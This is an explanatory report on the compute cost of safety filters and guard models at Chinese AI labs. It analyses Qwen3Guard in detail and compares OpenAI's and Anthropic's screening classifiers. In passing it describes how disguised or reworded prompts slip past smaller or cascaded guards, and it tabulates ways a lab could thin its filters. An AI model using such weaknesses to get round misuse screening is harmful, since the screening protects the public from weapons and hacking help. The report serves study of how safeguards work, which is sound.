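# Safety filters and scarce serving compute at Chinese AI labs

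## How a chatbot request is served, screened and rationed

A chatbot such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI's Kimi runs on a large language model, a program that reads and writes text in word fragments called tokens. Developers train the model once, over weeks or months, then run it for the public, which engineers call serving or inference. Serving needs specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), for every message a user sends. Companies also screen this traffic by matching messages against lists of forbidden words and by running guard models, usually small, that label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe.

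Most guard models need GPUs too, which is an ordinary running cost for a company with chips to spare. But DeepSeek in early 2025, and Zhipu and Moonshot in 2026, ran so short of serving capacity that they restricted access to their own products. Such a shortage gives a lab a motive to weaken its filters. The strength of that motive depends on where the filters sit and how much of the hardware they occupy.

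### The path of one request

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, traced this path from outside for Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2025 they asked each chatbot 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran the full set five times. They decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers, so they could see messages that never appeared on screen.

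An input filter first checks the prompt. All five services blocked some questions at this stage, before searching the web or producing any answer text. DeepSeek and Kimi returned a content-filter code instead of starting an answer, and Qwen rejected the request outright. If the prompt passes, the service may search the web. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu sometimes blocked a question after the search results arrived.

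The model handles a request in two stages, which *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes for the system that serves Kimi. In prefill, the model reads the whole input at once and stores its intermediate results in a cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading from that cache at every step. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory limits decode. In a one-hour sample of Kimi's traffic, the average request had 8,590 tokens of input and only 182 of output, which reflects Kimi's popularity for long documents. Many operators run the two stages on separate GPUs, because a long prefill on a shared GPU delays other users' answers, as *Callo* (2026) explains.

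An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. Ablove and colleagues sometimes saw text from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi appear on the screen and then be replaced by an error message. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the labs had already used most of the compute for a full answer before blocking it.

A request can also fail because the chips are at capacity. Qin and colleagues write that Moonshot could not usually add GPUs when load rose, so deciding which requests to reject became a central problem. Their system tries to reject requests early, because rejecting one after prefill wastes the computation already done. Other forms of rationing include sign-up limits, sales caps, queues, slower answers and higher prices.

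Outsiders can often tell a shortage of computing resources from a blocked message. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the reference page for developers who pay to use its models, lists one code for an answer that tripped a filter and another for an answer that stopped because computing resources ran short. Huawei Cloud documents the same two codes for the models it hosts. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* caps each account at 2,500 simultaneous requests for its flash model and 500 for the larger V4 Pro. The server drops any request that has waited ten minutes without starting. In January 2025 the company still promised developers that it set no rate limit. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) expressed surprise at this in *18th January 2025*.

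### What screening takes away from answering

Suppose a lab has a fixed stock of serving chips and uses compute F for filters and A for answers. The screening share is the filters' fraction of the total, s = F/(F + A). The screening overhead is the ratio of filter compute to answer compute, o = F/A. Dividing the numerator and denominator of s by A gives s = o/(1 + o), so o = s/(1 − s).

If the lab drops all screening, the compute for answers grows from A to A + F, so it can serve a fraction o = s/(1 − s) more answers. OpenAI has reported a share as high as 16% for safety reasoning around some launches. At that share, dropping all screening would allow about 19% more answers, compared with about 1% more at a 1% share. Halving the compute used by each check would allow 8.7% more answers at a 16% share and 0.5% more at a 1% share.

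These figures are upper bounds, partly because keyword lists run on ordinary processors, so deleting one frees almost no GPU time. Guard models also load prefill and decode unevenly. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that reads the prompt and outputs a single token, allow or block, so nearly all its work is prefill. A lab short of decode capacity would gain little from switching off such a guard until it moved the freed chips to decode.

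An input filter can save compute, because the main model doesn't have to answer the prompts the filter blocks. If the filter uses 1% of the compute needed for answering and blocks requests that would have used 2%, the lab saves a net 1%. The saving shrinks if users reword their questions and try again, or if the model would have refused in one short sentence anyway. Output filters save much less, because they act after the model has written most of its answer.

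For a guard that reads every token of an answer, the overhead is roughly the number of tokens a chip can write per second divided by the number a chip can screen. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 GPU screened 64 answers at once, at a total of 2,705 tokens a second. If a large model wrote 270 tokens a second per chip, a round number chosen for illustration, the overhead would be 10%. The true figure is probably lower, because a step for 64 answers took only 6.7% longer than a step for one, which suggests that the chip could have screened more at once. Checks on prompts alone can take very little compute. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a small classifier handled 193.6 requests a second on one older A100 GPU, or nearly 17 million a day at full load.

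Screening also delays the answer, separately from the compute it uses. *SentGuard* (2026) calculates the delay for a guard that takes 36 milliseconds per check and an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 sentence-sized chunks. One check at the end adds 36 milliseconds. If the model pauses after every chunk until the guard has cleared it, the 16 checks add more than half a second. If the model keeps writing during each check, the delay is only 36 milliseconds, provided the model writes no faster than about 280 tokens a second, so that the next ten tokens take at least as long to write as the check takes to run. If the guard can't keep up with the model, it limits how fast the user sees text, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out.

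A lab can avoid most of the screening delay by adding hardware, but in a shortage it lacks that hardware. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) gives an example from an unusual setting, a model that computes on encrypted text. When the guard ran on a second GPU, users waited no longer than they did without screening, but the guard kept the second GPU busy. When the guard and the model shared the same capacity, the system served eight screened requests instead of sixteen unscreened ones, so screening took 50% of the capacity. The share is far lower in ordinary services because their guards are much smaller than the models they screen.

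*ADTGuard* (2026) measured a monitor that runs inside the serving process. With the monitor, a request with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,024 of output took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, or 12.4% longer. If the chip can do nothing else during the extra 2.4 seconds, screening adds 12.4% to the compute used for the request and makes up 11% of the total.

### Ways to thin a filter

Thinning a filter means keeping it but making it weaker so that it uses less compute. The options below range from mild to total, and each would show up differently in outside tests of the service.

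| Step | What the lab saves | What a tester would see |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller guard model | Part of the cost of each check | Disguised or subtle prompts get through, blunt ones still fail |
| Prompts only | Every check on answers | Answers no longer break off midway |
| Only traffic that a keyword flags | Guard calls on everything else | Rewordings without the listed words always pass |
| A random sample | The checks it skips | The same prompt fails on one try and passes on the next |
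| Deletion after display | Repeated checks during writing | A full answer appears, then disappears |
| No screening on some products | All checks on those products | The app blocks a prompt that the developer interface answers |
| No screening at all | Everything | No filter codes anywhere, only the model's own refusals |

Some of these steps are also ordinary good engineering. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a chain that screens prompts first with a pattern match, then with a lightweight classifier on CPUs, and sends only the doubtful cases to a GPU model. The classifier settled 80% of prompts that resembled its training data, and the chain cut cost by up to a factor of five compared with running the GPU stage on everything. But the classifier confidently labelled 72% of attack prompts from unfamiliar sources harmless, so they never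 reached the better GPU model. A lab that moved to such a chain during a shortage could truthfully say that it still screened every prompt, even if it caught fewer attacks.

Ablove and colleagues recorded answers being deleted after display at three companies in a routine week, so deletion alone does not prove that a lab is rushing its checks. Checking only a random sample of answers would be even harder to detect, because language models word their answers differently each time and output filters react to the wording. Counting each service separately, Ablove and colleagues found 349 questions that an output filter stopped at least once in five tries, but only 29 that it stopped every time. A lab that began checking only half its answers would produce a similar pattern.

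The effects of a compute shortage on screening would be easier to detect in input filters. At DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, a question blocked at the input was blocked every time, so inconsistent blocking would be noticeable if a filter became overloaded or checked only a sample of prompts. A convincing test would repeat the same prompts at busy and quiet hours, and would also need measurements from before the shortage. Comparing labs would not be enough. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once and Doubao blocked 14, but that study contains no evidence linking the difference to chips.

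### Political content and dangerous misuse

"Filter" can mean two different things. A content filter enforces rules about what may be said, which in China include political rules with legal force. A typical target is a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989, which four of the five chatbots blocked at the input in both forms of Chinese. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model, calls such restrictions "local censorship" in its title. In any country, a misuse filter is meant to stop people from getting practical help with weapons, hacking or similar harm.

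A compute shortage may affect political and misuse screening differently. A keyword list catches politically sensitive names and dates fairly well and uses almost no compute. Requests for dangerous help are easier to disguise, so a good misuse filter relies on a guard model that can follow meaning, which uses GPUs. If a Chinese lab did economise, it would probably cut misuse screening first, because that uses more compute and the penalties for breaking the political rules are more obvious. This is an inference, and the evidence from March 2025 cannot test it. The researchers chose their 80 questions for political sensitivity, so the results don't show whether a chatbot screens for misuse.

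### Two claims about what a shortage does

Labs might be expected to cut screening because a lab at full capacity turns customers away and could sell the chip-hours that screening uses. The shortage of capacity is well supported. An article in Mint in mid-2025 identified chips for inference, rather than training, as the bottleneck for China's AI industry, and quoted Moonshot's complaint that its new Kimi K2 model was painfully slow. Qin and colleagues write that the volume of requests Kimi can serve directly affects revenue. The prediction that labs will cut screening needs more evidence, because it also requires that screening occupy enough GPUs to be worth cutting and that the lab believe neither its regulator nor its users will punish it for the cut.

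The rival claim is that screening takes little compute, that the law requires it, and that a lab finds it easier to keep a filter than to remove one. Ablove and colleagues support part of this claim, arguing that Chinese providers need separate filters because training a model to refuse is too unreliable to satisfy strictly enforced rules. Labs can also find capacity in other ways. Qin and colleagues report that the redesign of Moonshot's serving system let Kimi handle 75% more requests. Compared with that gain, a lab that uses 1% of its serving compute for screening would recover very little by removing its filters, and would take a legal risk to do so. A lab that uses 16% would have a much stronger reason to cut screening, and the rival claim would then depend on the legal requirement and on the ease of keeping a filter already in place.

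If the first claim is right, filters should weaken when queues are longest and recover when new chips arrive. If the rival claim is right, we should see labs ration users' access and leave the filters unchanged.

No writer is known to have directly argued either claim about Chinese labs' filters. The closest argument to the rival claim is in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which estimates that safety testing might add a thousandth to the cost of a frontier model. That estimate covers American labs' tests for dangerous abilities, and the cost of those tests, unlike that of screening, does not grow with each user's message. The argument about chips and safety in China has mostly been about whether American export controls count as a safety measure. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to the writer Zilan Qian, argues that they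 do because fewer actors with powerful AI means less existential risk. It does not consider how scarce chips might affect the filters on models that Chinese labs already serve.

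## Qwen3Guard: what it costs to run a guard model

Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models that Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2025 and described in a technical report the following month. The models are free to download and use commercially, so a lab that adopts one pays only for the chips it runs on. The team published the size and accuracy of every version, and other researchers have since timed several of them. These figures allow a rough estimate of what a lab would gain by shrinking or dropping such a guard.

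*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang et al., 2025) describes guard models with 0.6 billion (0.6B), 4 billion (4B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Each size comes in two designs, Gen and Stream, and covers 119 languages and dialects.

### Three labels and two designs

Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", to the usual "safe" and "unsafe", for text whose harm depends on the context or on whose rules apply. The operator chooses between strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode, which treats it as safe.

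The team added the "controversial" label because public test sets disagree about what counts as harmful. It scores guards by F1, a figure out of 100 that is high only if the guard catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms. The 8B Gen model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, a test set with strict rules, but 68.8 and 81.3 on OpenAI's more permissive moderation set. To find controversial examples for training, the team split its data in two, trained a stricter and a laxer model on each half, and used them to label the other half. It labeled a text controversial when the two models disagreed.

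The guard also labels the category of harm. The categories cover violence, non-violent crime such as hacking, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts such as hate speech, politically sensitive topics and copyright violation. Prompts have one additional category, jailbreaks, meaning attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. One Qwen3Guard model can therefore serve as both a content filter and a misuse filter.

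The definition of Qwen3Guard's political category is narrow. It covers the deliberate spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, so an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would fall outside it. But the guard may well flag more than the definition suggests, because the team tested it on an in-house Chinese set of 1,412 prompts and 4,038 answers on politically sensitive topics and did not explain how it decided which were harmful.

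Gen is an ordinary language model trained to moderate. It reads a block of instructions, the safety policy and the conversation, then writes a short verdict giving the severity, the category and, for answers, whether the chatbot refused. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average verdict is about 12 tokens long.

Stream keeps the body of the language model but replaces text generation with two small classifiers, called heads, attached to the last layer. One head classifies the user's prompt, and the other labels each token of the answer as it arrives. To avoid false alarms from a single odd token, Stream flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe or controversial.

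To train Stream, the team needed examples that mark the exact token at which an answer turns harmful. Human annotators rarely agree on that, so the team automated the labeling. They cut each harmful answer off after every token and had several models continue it. If Gen flagged at least 85% of the continuations, and a much larger model also judged the truncated text unsafe, that token became a candidate. The first candidate became the boundary. A lab that downloads the finished guard avoids this one-time expense.

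In its launch post, Qwen recommends Gen for sorting datasets and scoring answers during training, and Stream for live traffic. In the live set-up, the prompt goes to the chatbot and the guard at the same time. This keeps the delay short, but the chatbot may already have done part of its prefill on a prompt that the guard then blocks, so the guard saves less compute than an input filter that finishes before the chatbot starts.

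### The cost of re-reading

Suppose a chatbot writes a 1,024-token answer and the lab wants a check after every 32 tokens. Gen judges a whole text at a time, so without special engineering it starts again from the first token at each check. It reads 32 tokens at the first check, 64 at the second, and so on up to 1,024 at the thirty-second, for a total of 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 16,896 tokens. Stream reads each token once, so Gen reads 16.5 times as much.

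For an answer of L tokens with a check every c tokens, Gen reads L²/(2c) + L/2 tokens. With a check every 32 tokens, doubling an answer from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens almost quadruples the number of tokens Gen reads, to 66,560, but only doubles the number Stream reads. Zhao and colleagues timed this set-up with 32-token chunks and found that Stream's running time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while Gen's grew much faster. The gap is smaller for short answers. For an answer of 160 tokens, the average length in the tests behind *SentGuard*, Gen would read 480 tokens, three times as many as Stream.

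The simplest way to reduce the re-reading is to check less often. With a check every 256 tokens, Gen reads 2,560 tokens for the 1,024-token answer instead of 16,896. The user may then see up to 255 tokens of harmful text before the next check begins.

Caching is the better remedy. If the guard keeps a cache, as the chatbot does, each check processes only the 32 new tokens. Gen then processes 1,024 answer tokens in total, the same as Stream.

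Some difference remains because Gen's prompt puts the safety policy before the conversation and the rules for formatting the verdict after it. A cache can keep the policy, but Gen has to process the formatting rules again at every check because they follow newly added text. These rules are about 65 words, or perhaps 100 tokens. With a 12-token verdict each time, 32 checks add roughly 3,600 tokens, bringing the total to about 4,600, or 4.5 times what Stream processes.

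The cache also occupies GPU memory while the model writes the answer, and labs are often short of memory during decode. Stream needs this memory too, since its published code keeps a running state for each conversation. Much of Stream's advantage in the Qwen team's timing test therefore comes from caching, which a lab could also add to Gen.

### The guard's size against the generator's

The compute a model uses for each token grows roughly with the number of parameters active for that token. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek reports that 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active per token.

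Dividing each guard's size by 37 billion gives the estimated screening overhead, assuming the guard reads every token once, as Stream does. The formula s = o/(1 + o) from the previous section converts this overhead into a share of all serving compute.

| Guard | Screening overhead | Screening share | Extra answers if the lab drops the guard | Extra answers if it moves to 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
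| 0.6B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | none |
| 4B | 10.8% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| 8B | 21.6% | 17.8% | 21.6% | 19.7% |

On these figures, a lab could save most of the compute a large guard uses by switching to a smaller one. A lab that runs the 8B model on all its traffic could serve nearly 20% more answers by moving to the 0.6B model. Switching off the 0.6B model would add less than 2%. So if a shortage does push labs to cut back on a guard like this one, they have more reason to use a smaller version than to remove it.

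A guard model's design can affect overhead as much as its size does. If the 0.6B Gen model checked a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens without a cache, it would process 16.5 times as many tokens as Stream, for an overhead of about 27%. The 8B Stream model has 13 times as many parameters but a lower overhead of 22%.

### Why the size ratio is only rough

The time a guard model adds often differs from what its size would predict. *AERIC* (2026) contains the most direct test of Qwen3Guard, which ran the 4B Stream model beside an 8B chatbot, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics card. The chatbot answered 63 harmful prompts with at most 64 tokens each, and the guard checked each new piece of text as it arrived. Answers took 79.4% longer on average with the guard, compared with the 50% expected from the ratio of model sizes. The chatbot kept writing even when the guard raised an alarm, so the figure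 excludes any compute a lab would save by stopping early.

*Predict, Don't React* reports timings on Nvidia H100 chips for StreamGuard, a similar family of guard models. The 0.6B StreamGuard is built on the same Qwen3 model as the smallest Qwen3Guard. The table compares both papers' measurements with the predictions from model size.

| Guard | Chatbot | Ratio of sizes | Ratio of measured times |
|---|---|---|---|
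| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | Qwen3 8B | 50% | 79% |
| StreamGuard 0.6B | Llama 3 8B | 7.5% | 44% |
| StreamGuard 8B | Llama 3 8B | 100% | 97% |
| StreamGuard 0.6B | Llama 3 70B | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| StreamGuard 8B | Llama 3 70B | 11% | 9.6% |

The prediction holds fairly well for the 8B guard and fails badly for the 0.6B one. The 0.6B guard took 4.3 milliseconds per decision and a 1.7B version took 4.9, so nearly three times the parameters added only 14% to the time. Every step seems to include a fixed amount of time that has little to do with the model's size. Liu and colleagues also found that time grew much more slowly than model size when they ran Qwen3Guard-Gen on batches of eight texts. The 0.6B, 4B and 8B models took 33, 54 and 64 milliseconds per text, so the largest took only 1.9 times as long as the smallest, with 13 times the parameters.

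These times are for a lightly loaded guard and can be a poor guide to how much hardware a busy one needs. A server can process many users' texts in one step, called batching, which spreads the step's fixed time across all of them. In the HaloGuard 2.0 test described earlier, a step for 64 answers took barely longer than a step for one. A lab with millions of users can keep its guard's batches full, so its overhead for a 0.6B guard is probably closer to the 1.6% predicted from the model sizes than to the ratios measured in the small tests. A small company with little traffic would have much higher overhead.

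In the StreamGuard timings, the 70B chatbot ran on two H100s and each guard ran on one. The 8B guard therefore used 4.8% as much chip-time as the chatbot, half the figure in the table, and the 0.6B guard used 2.2%.

Qwen3Guard also needs much less memory than DeepSeek-V3. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights of the largest guard, the 8B model, take up 16 gigabytes, a fifth of one H100's memory. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, which requires at least nine H100s before storing any user's cache. The 8B guard's weights therefore need 2.4% as much memory as DeepSeek-V3's, although the guard has 22% as many active parameters. But the lab wastes the rest of the guard's chip if it can't fill it with useful work.

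Finally, a token takes less chip time to read in prefill than to write in decode, because a chip can process many input tokens at once. The AERIC test also included ShieldGemma-9B, a Google guard with no streaming design, which had to re-read the prompt and the answer so far after every eight tokens. For a 64-token answer, it read 288 answer tokens, or 4.5 times the length of the answer. Allowing for the guard's slightly larger size, a simple token count predicts an overhead of about 500%, even without the repeated prompts. The measured overhead was 159%. Counting tokens therefore overstated the overhead by a factor of three or more, and the 16.5-fold gap between Gen and Stream is probably smaller in practice for the same reason.

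Decoding slows down guards that write long verdicts. WildGuard, a 7B guard in the same test, raised the answer time by 217% although it is smaller than ShieldGemma. Liu and colleagues counted nearly 21 tokens in its average verdict, and it has to generate them one at a time at every check. That probably accounts for much of the difference.

With traffic like Kimi's, which has long documents and short answers, nearly all of a guard's work would be prefill, because about 98% of the tokens are in the prompt. The chatbot has to process those tokens too, so the ratio of the two models' sizes is a reasonable guide to the guard's overhead, unless the chatbot can reuse a cache from an earlier turn and the guard can't. If the chatbot skipped half of its prompt this way while the guard processed all of it, the guard's prefill overhead relative to the chatbot would double.

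The measurements suggest that a large lab with full batches would use a few per cent as much compute on a 0.6B guard as on answering, and 5% to 20% as much on an 8B guard. No Chinese lab is known to have published the figure for its own service.

### What a smaller guard misses

A smaller guard model may be the most tempting way to save compute. The table shows how much worse it performs, using the average F1 scores that Zhao and colleagues report.

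| Text | Design | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | Gen | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English prompts | Stream | 86.3 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| English answers | Gen | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| English answers | Stream | 79.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| Chinese prompts | Gen | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese prompts | Stream | 80.5 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Chinese answers | Gen | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Chinese answers | Stream | 81.9 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
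| Multilingual prompts | Gen | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual prompts | Stream | 64.4 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Multilingual answers | Gen | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |
| Multilingual answers | Stream | 70.6 | 75.5 | 75.8 |

In English and Chinese, the 8B model is barely better than the 4B model, and in some rows it is worse. A lab that moved from 8B to 4B would halve its guard's compute with almost no measured loss. Moving from 4B to 0.6B lowers scores by one to four points.

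The exception is multilingual prompts, where Stream's score falls from 82.7 at 8B to 64.4 at 0.6B, mostly in languages other than English and Chinese. In strict mode, the 0.6B Stream model scores 91.1 on the English prompts in that test, against 92.6 for the 8B model, and 80.3 on the Chinese ones, against 80.0. On Arabic it scores 71.7 against 81.2, and on a group of 30 less common languages 61.5 against 81.9. A Chinese lab that switched to the small guard would therefore screen its home market about as well as before, and screening would weaken mostly for foreign users.

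Political screening also holds up well in the smaller models. On the Qwen team's in-house Chinese political prompts, the Gen models score 84.3, 88.1 and 88.6 in strict mode, from smallest to largest. The best rival guard scored 48.3, and most scored below 20. The Qwen team wrote both the guard and the test, which gives its models an advantage over rivals, but the comparison between sizes is fairer. A lab that worried mainly about its regulator would have little reason to pay for the 8B model.

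All these averages somewhat overstate the guard's performance. For each test set, the team counted whichever mode scored higher, strict or loose, but an operator can't choose the mode after seeing the answers. In either mode alone, the 8B Gen model's published English prompt scores average about 86, compared with the reported 90.0. That is slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an earlier guard. The 0.6B model drops by a similar amount, from 88.1 to about 85, so the gap between sizes hardly changes.

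The choice of mode affects detection more than the choice of size. When Liu and colleagues ran the Gen models themselves, the strict 0.6B model caught 94.0% of harmful prompts and the strict 8B model 94.9%. In loose mode the same models caught 76.8% and 78.0%. Strict mode raised more false alarms, and its overall accuracy on prompts was about six points lower. A lab under pressure from annoyed users might switch to loose mode, but this would not help a lab short of chips, because the guard does the same work in either mode and the chatbot has to answer the extra prompts that get through.

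Live screening also depends on how quickly the guard reacts. For the test, human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each harmful answer. Stream's first alarm fell inside that sentence in about 86% of 813 answers. The team discarded answers on which the annotators disagreed, so the test left out ambiguous cases, which are presumably harder. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before the answer, are more difficult to screen. On 569 examples that included such text, Stream caught the harmful content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases. In the other third, a user watching the text appear could have read at least a paragraph before the guard reacted, if it reacted at all.

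*Predict, Don't React* reports an independent test of Qwen3Guard on the Qwen team's published set of final answers, using a looser criterion that also counts alarms before the marked sentence. The strict 0.6B Stream model raised the alarm in time for 88.3% of answers and missed 9.6% altogether, while the strict 8B model was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. In this test, the 0.6B model missed about one more harmful answer in every 60 than the 8B model did.

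Qwen3Guard is weak at detecting subtle harm at any size. In the *AERIC* tests, the 4B Stream model scored 0.683 on DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which the harm depends on context and not on any single phrase. The score is the probability that the guard ranks a harmful reply above a harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. *AERIC* promotes a rival method, but its own monitor scored only 0.714.

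The gap between small and large guard models may be wider for deliberately disguised requests than these tests show. Zhao and colleagues warn that users who paraphrase or obscure a request may get past the guard. Fixed test sets include few attempts to reword a prompt until it works, and a small model with a weaker grasp of meaning should be easier to fool this way. The one-to-four-point loss may therefore be a minimum, though the size comparisons above don't test this.

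### Rewriting answers, and training the model instead

The lab decides what happens after a guard raises an alarm, and some options use more compute than the check itself. The Qwen team tried Stream 4B with CARE, a method that deletes the last stretch of text after an alarm and has the chatbot rewrite it, up to five times. The chatbot was the small Qwen3-4B, and most of the test prompts were harmful. A larger Qwen model judged 47.5% of the answers safe without the guard and 85.7% with it. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 when the chatbot reasoned first. The chatbot generates these tokens, so the size ratio doesn't include them. On ordinary traffic, where few answers trigger an alarm, the average would be far lower.

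The team also tried using the guard in training instead of during serving. They trained Qwen3-4B further, using Gen 4B to score its answers and a second model to reward helpfulness so that the chatbot would not simply learn to refuse. With no guard running, the retrained chatbot answered 86.5% of the same test prompts safely, almost exactly the rate live screening had achieved. With reasoning switched on, it reached 83.4%, against 72.0% for the guard and rewriting.

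Retraining the model is attractive for a lab that is short of serving chips, because it uses training compute once and then saves the compute a guard would use on every request. The retrained model did lose some ability, with its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, falling from 55.9 to 51.2 in reasoning mode. Training also can't easily keep up with a list of banned topics that changes from week to week, while a keyword list can be updated in minutes. Ablove and colleagues' argument that Chinese providers need separate filters applies here, since a model that answers safely 86.5% of the time would still break a strict rule more than one time in eight under this kind of pressure.

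### Whether Alibaba uses it

Alibaba sells screening to its cloud customers through a service called AI Guardrails, which Qwen describes in the launch post as "powered by Qwen3Guard technology". The post gives no price and does not mention Alibaba's own Qwen chatbot. The technical report covers training and testing but does not describe a deployment on the chatbot either.

Ablove and colleagues found input and output filters on the Qwen chatbot in March 2025, six months before Qwen3Guard came out. Those filters may have been an early version of Qwen3Guard or something unrelated. Alibaba could have moved the chatbot to Qwen3Guard since then, as it would be a little odd to sell customers a guard that the company did not trust for itself, but that is a guess. The only live use of the technology that Alibaba documents in the launch post is AI Guardrails, which it sells to customers.

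If Alibaba ran short of chips, it would probably cut back first on screening for its free chatbot, because that screening brings in no money directly. Customers pay for AI Guardrails, so the revenue may cover the cost of the chips that run it, and dropping checks would mean failing to deliver something the company has sold. Neither the launch post nor the technical report mentions any shortage of serving capacity at Alibaba, so it is unclear whether the company has ever had to ration access.

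## What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on screening, and how the cost has fallen

The American lab OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety checks took up to 16% of its compute around some launches. Anthropic, the American lab that develops the Claude chatbot, reported cutting the compute used by one set of filters from about 24% of the compute used for answering to about 1% between January 2025 and January 2026. Much of Anthropic's method is public, so a lab short of chips could in principle copy it instead of dropping its filters.

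### OpenAI's two-step review

The 16% figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two free guard models that work like an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. An ordinary guard model learns to classify text as safe or unsafe from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the rules behind the labels. Safety Reasoner takes a written policy along with the text to check, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. OpenAI can change a rule by editing the policy, which takes less time than retraining a classifier.

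This reasoning uses a lot of compute because the model writes it out token by token before giving a verdict. In sensitive domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore first runs a small, fast classifier that decides only whether a text touches on the domain. OpenAI sets this classifier to miss as few relevant texts as possible, even if it flags many harmless ones, such as a student's homework question about cells. Safety Reasoner then reviews only the flagged texts. Sometimes it does so after the user has the answer, which shortens the wait but saves no compute.

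OpenAI gives 16% as the top of a range. It often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks turn up in practice. The usual figure is presumably lower, but OpenAI has not published one. "Total compute" could mean the compute for the newly launched product or for something wider.

### What Anthropic's 23.7% measured

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two guard models to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. One screened the prompt, and the other screened the answer as Claude wrote it and could stop it at any token. Both were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and they guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests, the guarded system blocked 95% of attempts to get forbidden information, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It also refused an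 extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

The team estimated the 23.7% from prices rather than by timing chips. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service, with an average prompt of 19,323 tokens and an average answer of 607, and multiplied the tokens each model would read and write by Anthropic's public price for that model. Since 97% of the tokens that the classifiers read came from prompts, the result depends mostly on how much cheaper Haiku is than Sonnet at reading a prompt. The same filters would add a smaller percentage to the cost of a service with short prompts and long answers, because the main model's writing costs more per token than its reading.

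Prices are an imperfect stand-in for compute because they include a profit margin that may differ between models. The estimate is also for an efficient implementation, in which the classifier reads each finished answer once and its fixed instructions are cached.

### Where the saving came from

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's filters in stages. The table gives the compute each version used, relative to a recent version of the old pair of classifiers (set at 100). A "serious failure" is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

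| Version | Compute | Serious failures per million test queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier on everything, larger one on about 10% | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe on everything, larger classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The filter worked better when it read the prompt and the answer together, because some answers look harmless without the question. But this raised the cost by half, since a Haiku-sized model now screened every answer in place of a smaller one.

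The team then cut the compute used for screening by a factor of 5.4. A newer classifier model and a more efficient serving pipeline account for a factor of three. The remaining factor of 1.8 came from a cascade, in which a lighter model checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. The lighter model used about a third as much compute as the heavier one and flagged about 10% of exchanges. False flags were acceptable because a flag only sent the exchange to the second model.

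The first model in that cascade used 77% of the screening compute because it ran on all traffic. The final version replaces it with a probe, described below, that uses almost no compute, which leaves 23% of the original total. The share of traffic passed on also fell from about 10% to 5.5%, a factor of 0.55. The table's figure of 3.5 is 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55.

The old filters added 23.7% to serving compute, and the new ones use 3.5% as much compute as the old, so they add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the overhead as roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage looks small partly because Opus was Anthropic's most expensive line of models. If the guarded model took a fifth as much compute to run and the filter took the same amount, the overhead would be 5%.

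Another reason these filters use little compute is that they look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about. A filter that also covered hate speech, fraud and politics would probably send more traffic to the more compute-intensive check.

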